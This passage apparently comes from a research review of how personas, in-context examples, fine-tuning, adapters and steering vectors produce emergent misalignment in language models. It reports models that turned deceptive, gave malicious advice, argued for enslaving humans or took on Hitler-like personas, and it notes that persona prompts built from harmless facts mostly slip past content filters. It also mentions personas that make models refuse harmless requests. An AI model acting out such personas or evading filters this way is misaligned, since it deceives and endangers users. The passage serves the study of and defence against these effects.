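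Requests to change both attributes give better evidence that the model links them. Llama-3.3-70B had a median error of 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues also tried giving more detailed instructions, asking the model to explain its edits, and telling it to change nothing else. Some of these prompts helped, but orthogonality stayed high. Reinforcement learning on the simpler task cut Llama-3.1-8B's total error from 0.300 to 0.119 but left orthogonality about the same, at 0.160. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

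### Assigned personas

A persona prompt names a whole character, which leaves the model much more to fill in. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) created roughly two dozen personas by setting Big Five traits high or low, including some manipulative and narcissistic ones. They put a description of each persona, about 50 words long, in the system prompt, sent the models harmful requests from eight areas such as medicine and privacy, and used an automatic classifier to count unsafe answers.

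Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of the requests when it had no persona and to 17.3% on average when it had one. In a second condition, Li and colleagues added five harmless example conversations in which the assistant spoke in character.

| Model | Unsafe answers, description only | Unsafe answers, description and five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% |
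| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% |

The averages hide large differences between personas. On Llama, a conscientious and agreeable persona gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time, while another did so 41.4% of the time. The order from safest to most dangerous was similar on all four models, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. The content of the description therefore strongly affects the risk, and a developer could predict some of that risk by reading it.

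On Llama and Gemma, the examples removed most of the danger. Perhaps showing the character in everyday conversation limited what the description implied. Harmless examples may also make a model slightly safer by themselves, since five neutral conversations without a persona lowered Llama's rate from 3.3% to 2.8%. Neither explanation accounts for why the examples made little difference on the two Qwen models.

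Personas can also make a model refuse too much. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that, at the start of conversations, models with an assigned persona were more likely to answer harmful requests and also more likely to refuse harmless ones. A persona can also be chosen for safety. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%, but expert personas reduced accuracy.

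### Harmful examples and unrelated questions

Researchers first saw emergent misalignment in fine-tuned models. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples in the prompt could produce it without fine-tuning. They gave models examples of bad behaviour from one narrow domain and then asked harmless questions about other topics.

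The effect appeared in the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen model families. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the domain, and as few as two examples could be enough to produce them. Larger models were typically more susceptible. Explicit reasoning before the answer did not reliably prevent the effect.

Afonin and colleagues explain this by saying that harmful examples create a conflict between being safe and following the context, both of which models learn to do. If that is right, telling a model to put safety first should reduce misalignment and telling it to put the context first should increase it, and both predictions held. But this is a fairly weak test, because almost any model that follows instructions would behave more safely when told to put safety first, whatever had caused the misalignment.

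### Text to imitate and text to consult

"Context" is also vague, because the same harmful sentence can reach a model as an earlier assistant answer, a quoted document or the output of a software tool. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful text fixed and changed only how they presented it.

Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers about finance or extreme sports, either as completed exchanges followed by an open slot for the next response, or as excerpts from documents. They then asked it 64 questions, and repeated the test with ten different sets of eight answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses, and they counted a response as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

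With the finance examples, 30.6% of answers were misaligned when the text appeared as exchanges, compared with 0.6% when it appeared as documents. With the sports examples, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. Some of the questions touched on money or physical risk, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. On these, 28.6% of answers were still misaligned with the finance exchanges and 31.4% with the sports exchanges, so the effect had spread beyond the topic of the examples.

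A further test with one set of finance answers separated the features of the prompt:

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with an open slot at the end | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| Log of the assistant's replies | 3.9% |
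| Log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

When Liu and colleagues replaced the harmful answers with safe ones of the same length, the instruction to imitate produced no misaligned answers. Gemini therefore gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained both harmful text and a cue to continue it.

The two highest rates are hardly side effects, because those prompts included instructions to copy the style and attitude of reckless text. The 37.5% rate is more troubling because that prompt had no such instructions, and its layout alone was enough to cause imitation. Developers use the same layout for ordinary examples when they want the model to continue a pattern. Here, the pattern also spread unintentionally from finance to other topics.

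Models also differ in how much the apparent source of a text affects whether they continue it. When instructed to continue the finance text, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the text appeared as the assistant's own earlier replies, but only 1.0% of the time if it appeared as tool output. For Gemini, the figures were 52.4% and 44.8%. The safety-against-context explanation would have to specify which parts of the context matter for each model.

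### Why some researchers found no effect

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in fine-tuned models, in *Emergent Misalignment*, but could not reproduce it with examples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues also found no misaligned answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, but with only 32 answers per condition, they could easily have missed a rate of a few per cent.

The choice of model could explain the disagreement. Betley and colleagues saw misalignment from fine-tuning most clearly in GPT-4o, while Afonin and colleagues tested four model families, none of them from OpenAI.

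The number of examples could also matter, though adding more does not always increase misalignment. About 40% of Gemini's answers were misaligned when the prompt contained two to eight of the finance examples, but only 7.8% were with 64, because the model refused more often. A test with a long prompt could therefore miss an effect that a short prompt would reveal. Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples for this comparison, so the decline may be due to the particular examples added or to the length of the prompt.

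The third possible cause is format, since the rate on Gemini ranged from 0% to 68% across formats with the same harmful text. Any one of these differences could have hidden the effect, so the failure to reproduce it doesn't contradict the later result. Finding the cause would require repeating the original test and changing the model, the number of examples and the format one at a time.

The evidence on model size is less settled than Afonin and colleagues suggest. Liu and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, with eight examples in the prompt. The smallest model gave misaligned answers 2.7% of the time, the highest rate, and 2.0% of the time when the text appeared as documents instead. The three larger models gave no misaligned answers when the text appeared as examples. Long prompts full of reckless text mostly made the open models refuse or write incoherently.

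### Weird generalisation

Harmless examples can also have broad effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow, harmless data and saw large changes in their behaviour in other contexts, which they named weird generalisation. In the best-known case, training a model on outdated bird names led it to act as if it were living in the 19th century, as Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. The effects of Betley's six datasets included personas from other eras and a slant towards Israel. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat report that models fine-tuned on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers expressed matching political views on distant subjects.

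Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put the original datasets into the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. This allows a rare comparison between examples and fine-tuning on the same data. One dataset contains harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, written as questions and answers, such as that the speaker was born in Austria near the German border. No single fact identifies him. Berczi and colleagues varied the number of facts, then asked the model who it was and, in separate conversations, what it thought about unrelated matters.

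Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler in half of its answers after about six facts, and in nearly all of them after 15. On five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, its alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. These questions leave a lot of room for a dictator's views. On a wider set of 38 questions, which also covered daily life and science, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

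Only some of the datasets worked in the prompt:

| Dataset | Result with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Facts about Hitler | Nearly 100% identification on Llama, about 90% on GPT-4.1 |
| The Terminator as a killer in 1984 | About 30% evil answers on Llama, 70 to 79% on GPT-4.1 |
| US presidents | 40 to 60% of answers related to the president |
| Outdated bird names | Almost no change with up to 90 examples |
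| German cities | Almost no change with up to 90 examples |
| Israeli dishes | Almost no change with up to 90 examples |

Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt need to point to a coherent character who appears often in the model's original training data. They treat each fact as evidence for one character over another. Facts about Hitler's life point to one man, whereas old bird names suggest only a historical period. A simpler difference is that the biographical facts are in the first person, so they indicate who is supposed to be speaking, while a list of birds does not.

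In these data, the effects of fine-tuning spread at least as widely as those of examples, and much further for three datasets. This doesn't hold for every kind of learning. Although fine-tuning can change which century a model seems to come from, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) points out that models often fail to use facts from fine-tuning in simple ways, such as reversing a relation they have learned.

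In a follow-up with nine characters and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that identification passed 50% after three to ten facts. Models fully adopted the personas of harmless characters with almost no misalignment, but as harmful characters they voiced those characters' typical views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. The prompts are also hard to detect because each fact is harmless. Content filters flagged 3% of the prompts, compared with 24 to 33% of equivalent direct instructions.

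Counterexamples can confine a persona to prompts with particular formatting. Berczi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, and put formatting tags around only the Hitler facts. Llama then adopted the Hitler persona almost every time a question had the tags, and behaved more normally when it didn't.

### Role-play and real changes in values

A reader who tried to repeat the Hitler experiment with Llama got a different result. When asked about gender roles, the model discussed what the person in the examples would probably think instead of answering as him. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too, and that persona induction through examples is largely role-play.

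In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, then tested how deep such role-play goes. They used several methods to make GPT-4.1 take on the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and scored persona depth and value drift from 0 to 1. Persona depth is how firmly the model speaks as the character and stays in role under pressure. Value drift is mostly how far its answers move towards harm.

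| Method | Persona depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with the name only | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt with the name and an instruction to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The model given examples introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. The fine-tuned model suggested finding compromising material from the journalists' pasts.

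The full system prompt caused the most drift, but it explicitly told the model to answer every later question as Voldemort would. The prompt with only the name is a better test of side effects because it gave no such instruction. It produced a deeper persona than fine-tuning did, with less than half the drift. For this character and model, fine-tuning changed values the most among the methods that didn't explicitly request a change.

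A second judge model gave similar scores, but the result may not carry over to other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a persona depth of only 0.35 with a system prompt, compared with 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B. Several early findings also disappeared when Berczi and colleagues replaced leading test questions with open ones.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They then gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of historical figures such as Darwin, and checked whether this changed how the model internally represented claims that those figures believed but that are now known to be false.

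Instructions, examples and fine-tuning on in-character answers changed what the model said when playing historical figures, but had little effect on how it represented the truth. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, fine-tuning raised the scores of the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05. When fine-tuning instead caused emergent misalignment in the same model, the scores of false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The misaligned model also defended false claims 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14.2% for the model fine-tuned to play historical figures.

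Berczi and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned personas are generally less like role-play than those induced by examples. Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the training data, because fine-tuning on a historical character left the model's representation of truth almost unchanged. The historical and misaligned models were tested on different false claims, however, so the comparison is imperfect. Sturgeon and colleagues induced emergent misalignment only by fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a few reckless answers in a prompt can shift a model's representation of truth in the same way.

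## How fine-tuning on narrow data changes behaviour broadly

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a survey failed to predict this result.

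### The insecure-code experiment

The training set held 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code. Each answer contained a vulnerability and no warning about it. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), the researchers also removed comments and variable names that hinted at security.

Betley and colleagues ran two controls, one using secure code and the other keeping the insecure code but giving a harmless reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that neither caused the same broad misalignment. The second control is more informative because its code was nearly identical to the original. If learning to write insecure code were enough to cause broad misalignment, that model should have become misaligned too. The original examples implied that the assistant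 was hiding a flaw from its user, whereas the control examples implied that it was supplying what the user had asked for.

How often a model gives misaligned answers after narrow fine-tuning depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The rate also depends on the model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that it was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

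Giving a harmless reason for the insecure code doesn't prevent misalignment in every model. When Nadaf repeated this control on Qwen2.5-14B, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, while training on the same code with an educational purpose led to them 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. A journal version of the original work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, and by then other researchers had found many more kinds of data that cause this misalignment.

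### Beyond code

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Wrong answers in every field made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. Misalignment appeared even when only 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong.

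Forgetting safety training during fine-tuning can't fully explain the misalignment in these experiments. Wang and colleagues repeated them on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

The format of the data matters as well as the content. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, presented the same material as either chat or code. For example, they turned bad medical advice into functions that return it. The code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average across the models and datasets they tested. Insecure code may therefore have a weak effect partly because it looks so unlike the test questions.

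### Why training can find a broad solution

Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the loss, which is high when the model gives the training answers a low probability. If the data consist of bad medical advice, the model could become reckless about medicine only (a narrow change) or about everything (a broad change). Both changes reduce the loss, and the data contain no questions on other topics where the broad change would raise it.

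An invented example with two adjustable numbers shows why training may favour the broad change. The number b raises recklessness on every topic, and n raises it only on medical questions. Suppose that b has twice the effect of n, because the model already has a general representation of reckless people from its original training:

recklessness on medical questions = b + 0.5n

recklessness on other questions = b

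Each training step changes b (recklessness on all questions) and n (extra recklessness on medical questions only) in proportion to their effect on medical answers, so b grows twice as fast as n. Training reaches a medical score of 5 and stops at b = 4 and n = 2. Recklessness on all other questions has also risen by 4, although no training example mentioned them. The narrow solution, b = 0 and n = 10, fits the data equally well, but its total change has length 10 instead of about 4.5. Even if b and n were equally effective, training would stop at 2.5 for each, and half of the change would still affect other questions.

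Soligo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Models can learn a narrow solution with an extra term in the loss, but the general solution reached a lower loss, held up better when perturbed, and had more influence on the model's predictions for text like that used in its original training. Kaczér and colleagues report that it also needed a smaller change to the weights.

### The KL penalty

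The extra term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For each next token, it compares the probabilities from the model in training, p, with those from the original model, q:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

If the probabilities are unchanged, the divergence is zero. If the original model gave "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and the new model gives each 50%, it is 0.51. Training then minimises

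total loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL divergence

where λ sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to its original behaviour. In the two-number example, a penalty on non-medical questions would hold b near zero and leave n free to grow.

Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty on Qwen2.5-7B with λ = 0.1, using four datasets of harmful answers. They measured misalignment on general questions and on questions from the same field as the training data:

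| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment on every dataset, but also 31 to 62% of the behaviour that the data were meant to teach. This second loss occurred partly because Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the training examples themselves, which also limited how much of the intended behaviour the model learned. Each figure comes from a single training run.

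The same penalty can block harmless learning that requires a large change. Kaczér and colleagues tried to teach the model arithmetic with swapped symbols, where a plus sign might mean multiplication. On the three versions with swapped symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0 to 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese.

The narrow solution is also fragile. Kaczér and colleagues note that in Soligo and colleagues' experiments, misalignment spread again after a little more training without the penalty. This fits the idea that the narrow solution exists but ordinary training moves the model away from it.

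### Shared directions inside the model

If models have a general representation of bad characters, different harmful datasets should change the same thing inside them. Very small LoRAs provide some evidence. With a rank of r = 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so for an input h the adapter adds

(A · h) × B

A rank-1 adapter always adds the same direction, B, with a strength that depends on the input, so it works much like a steering vector of variable strength. Wang and colleagues report that Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. Anna Soligo and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector from a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing its direction from several different misaligned models made them more aligned.

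Wang and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. They compared the activity of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most, and steered the model with each one. The feature that affected misalignment most is normally active on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several other features with strong effects were related to sarcasm and satire.

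Wang and colleagues infer that models learn many characters from their original training text. In their view, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, which also strengthens those characters' other behaviour. Some of o3-mini's written reasoning fits this account. After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, the model sometimes said it had a "bad boy" persona.

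Nadaf tested whether training on bad advice needs a small set of activation directions to cause broad misalignment. To find the directions, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical answers after describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, then compared the activations. Removing these directions throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the model trained without these directions also failed to learn the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether they are needed for misalignment to spread beyond the bad advice or for giving bad advice at all.

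Li and colleagues dispute that there is a single direction for misalignment. On Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing that model's own direction reduced it to 1.3%. There is therefore good support for a direction shared across bad-advice datasets, but not for one shared across all harmful datasets.

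Li and colleagues also used the original model's activations to measure how similar each of 822 test questions was to the training data. The less similar a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. They take this to mean that fine-tuning does not just switch on a general evil persona. But their prompt asked for evil behaviour in general, and their in-context examples were evil answers to general questions. A fairer comparison would put the insecure code in the prompt.

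Some other reported signs have been hard to reproduce. Earlier work described a sudden turn in the direction of a LoRA's weights when misalignment appears. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the misalignment on Qwen2.5-14B but did not consistently find such turns alongside it.

### Is overtraining the cause?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue that broad misalignment comes from continuing to train a model after it has learned its task. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure or secure code, with two random seeds for each. They then asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed them. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 10. A model counted as emergently misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained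 on secure code.

Only two models met this standard with both seeds: DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B. Three others met it with one seed. For each of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein searched the saved copies of the model for the last one with no significant misalignment. On average, those copies had already acquired 93% of the final ability to write insecure code. Five had at least 90%, and the other two had 75% and 87%. In one DeepSeek run, the copy came from step 8 of 40.

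OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide such intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so the researchers instead reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 3% of the default. This cut the difference between the insecure and secure versions from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. A test with 720 completions per model can miss a small difference, and Schreiber and Goldstein used the same test to choose each stopping point and to declare it safe. New questions might reveal some misalignment at step 8.

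The result also fits the account of Soligo and colleagues better than the paper's title suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein measured whether the model wrote insecure code. Even after the model does so reliably, training can keep lowering the loss by making the exact answers in the data more probable. As long as the loss can fall, training can keep strengthening the broad solution. Early stopping may work because it ends training before the broad change is large enough to alter what the model writes.

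There is some evidence of such hidden changes. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, when only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active but the misalignment score was still zero. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more probable relative to aligned ones. The effect was slightly larger than when the same code had an educational purpose. But a first step on harmless chat shifted the probabilities in the same direction, so most of that early shift isn't specific to harmful data.

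In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (June 2026) tested more directly whether ordinary training can reach a narrow solution. They found that misalignment generally rose as the training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate to push the model towards other solutions. If a narrow solution were easy to reach, some runs should have combined a low loss with better behaviour on general questions. They found no meaningful difference of that kind, and the small differences they saw shrank as they collected more answers.

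The two studies used different data, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the good results from early stopping. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained their models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after only 38.6% of training. Stopping early never prevented this while keeping at least 90% of task performance. Financial advice is more like medical advice than like code, so Zhang and colleagues' result is to be expected. Overtraining is therefore a reasonable explanation for misalignment when the training data are very different from the behaviour being tested, as with code, but it does not explain the effect of bad advice.

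The fine-tuning method can also affect how broadly behaviour changes. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and found misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with low-rank LoRA, but only 0.3% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that full fine-tuning is flexible enough to learn the narrow solution, while a small adapter has to reuse something general. With bad medical advice as the training data, however, full fine-tuning produced misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. These results come from one model family, but they are a reason not to assume that LoRA has fewer side effects because it changes less of the model.

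### One misalignment rate can hide different changes

Most of these experiments summarise behaviour as a single misalignment rate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) present EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately: hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They released it in November 2026 with results for 104 models, made by fine-tuning eight open models separately on each of 13 datasets.

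The benchmark has 3,202 test items. For each dataset, Domingues and colleagues removed items from the same field, so that a model trained on insecure code could not score as emergently misaligned for writing malware. They then measured each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 50% of answers before training and in 75% afterwards, the shift is 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for six of the models. Ability is the average change on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The last column is the change in the share of coherent answers.

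| Model | Overall shift | Deception | Sycophancy | Ability (points) | Coherence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

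Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B have similar overall shifts, but Gemma-3-4B became much more deceptive and hardly more sycophantic. Gemma-4-31B looks almost unaffected overall, yet its deception score shifted by 0.425. But deception was already common before training, so a large shift on this scale can correspond to a modest rise in the actual rate.

The eight questions from the original experiment miss many of these differences. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The misalignment rate is still a fair guide to the overall size of the change, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

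Lost ability can also look like misalignment. A model that gives a false answer because it knows less may score as hallucinating, although its character hasn't changed. Ministral-3-14B had the largest overall shift and the largest loss of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may come from lost ability. But Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability with a much smaller shift, which suggests that lost ability isn't the main cause of the shifts. EMERGE also leaves out incoherent answers, so when a model produces many of them, the measured shift covers only the remaining answers.

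The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B doesn't show that newer models are safe from the effect. The training may have had less influence on this model because its design differs from the others and the LoRA changed the attention parts in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

EMERGE shows no clear link between model size and misalignment, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67. The results are compatible because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion. But a model does not have to be very large to be consistently misaligned, as Ministral-3-14B shows.

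### Fine-tuning with harmless data

Fine-tuning on data without harmful content can still weaken a model's safety. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Wang and colleagues recount that a very small number of harmless examples can have the same effect if they show an assistant that always accepts instructions. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a later study in which fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%.

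Losing refusals, which makes a model comply with more harmful requests, is different from emergent misalignment, which makes it give harmful answers to innocent questions. One can occur without the other. For example, the misaligned models that Rao and colleagues trained showed no strong change on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause a little misalignment. When Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on secure code, misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0.1% to 1.3%, and incoherent answers rose from 1.1% to 10.7%. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice caused neither problem. The harm from secure code may therefore come from training a chat model on code, whatever the code's quality.

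Fine-tuning can also strengthen faults that a model already has. The version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before fine-tuning, including suggestions of suicide to people who had asked for ordinary advice. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people up to tripled its misalignment, mostly of the same few types. Training on wrong advice, by contrast, made the model misaligned across all kinds of questions.

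### Adapters for personality traits

Developers may also fine-tune a model to change its personality, as with the warm chatbots that made more factual errors. In a recent experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, researchers trained ten LoRAs, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five traits. For each LoRA, they wrote a short description of a character, used DPO to favour answers that fitted it, and then fine-tuned the model on its own reflections and conversations in that character.

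Each adapter changed its own trait the most, but changing one trait also shifted others. At normal strength, most adapters had little effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. Some personality LoRAs for Gemma-2-2B did worse, clearly lowering knowledge scores, though the models and training methods differ. Multiplying an adapter's weight change, ΔW, by a number could strengthen, weaken or reverse its trait, and adding adapters together combined their traits. Accuracy often began to fall when the strengths of five combined adapters totalled more than about 2.

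The larger side effects were on safety. Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests, possibly because the description of the trait included concern for others and the model lost some of that. Raising agreeableness made the model harder to trick into harmful answers, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Adding the adapter for high conscientiousness kept most of the gain in safety and removed nearly all of the extra refusals.

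As a control, the researchers trained an eleventh adapter in the same way, but with a description that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. This adapter still changed how often the model apologised when a user objected to a correct answer, and the change was almost as large as with the high-agreeableness adapter. Some of what looks like a side effect of a trait therefore comes from the training procedure, and comparing the trait adapters only with the original model would not reveal this.

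## How a steering vector changes behaviours it was not built for

Steering leaves the model's weights alone, so its side effects have to come from the way later layers respond to one added vector. Those layers take in the residual stream by multiplying it by their own weights. For a single row of weights r, the result after steering is

r · (h + αv) = r · h + α(r · v)

Only the first term depends on the text, so a vector for frankness adds the same amount whether the user asks about tax, poetry or an illness. The second term is zero only if r and v are at right angles. Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, positive or negative. That is small, but each layer has thousands of rows, and a vector that controls a behaviour must have a much larger cosine similarity with some of them.

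Adding a steering vector shifts the residual stream, which changes the updates that later layers compute. Attention carries part of the shift to later positions. The vector itself also remains in the stream up to the final matrix, which scores possible next tokens.

Steering adds the same vector for every text, but the effect depends on the text. Suppose that a neuron in a feed-forward layer becomes active only when its input exceeds 1, and steering adds 0.3 to that input. A text that gave 0.9 now activates the neuron, while a text that gave −3 still doesn't. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as "a context-gated steering vector", because it adds one fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. The strength of an ordinary steering vector doesn't depend on the context.

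### Why strong steering breaks the text

Most current models rescale the stream to a standard length before each part processes it. Suppose that the text's vector and the steering vector have equal lengths and are at right angles, and that the steering vector is added at strength α. After rescaling, the text's component makes up 1/√(1 + α²) of the total length, which is 71% at α = 1, 32% at α = 3 and 10% at α = 10. At high strength, the later layers therefore receive nearly the same input at every position, whatever the user wrote. The model tends to repeat a few tokens, and because it also receives its own output as input, this repetition makes further repetition more likely.

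Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, measured the collapse in coherence on Qwen3.5-27B. They added vectors derived from insecure code at the first 16 layers and sent the model 313 harmful requests. At strength 1, every answer was coherent and only one was harmful. At strength 2.5, 37.4% of the answers were both coherent and harmful. That share fell to 12.8% at strength 3 and to zero at strength 5, but the model had not become safer. Only 20% of its answers were coherent at strength 3, and 1.3% at strength 5.

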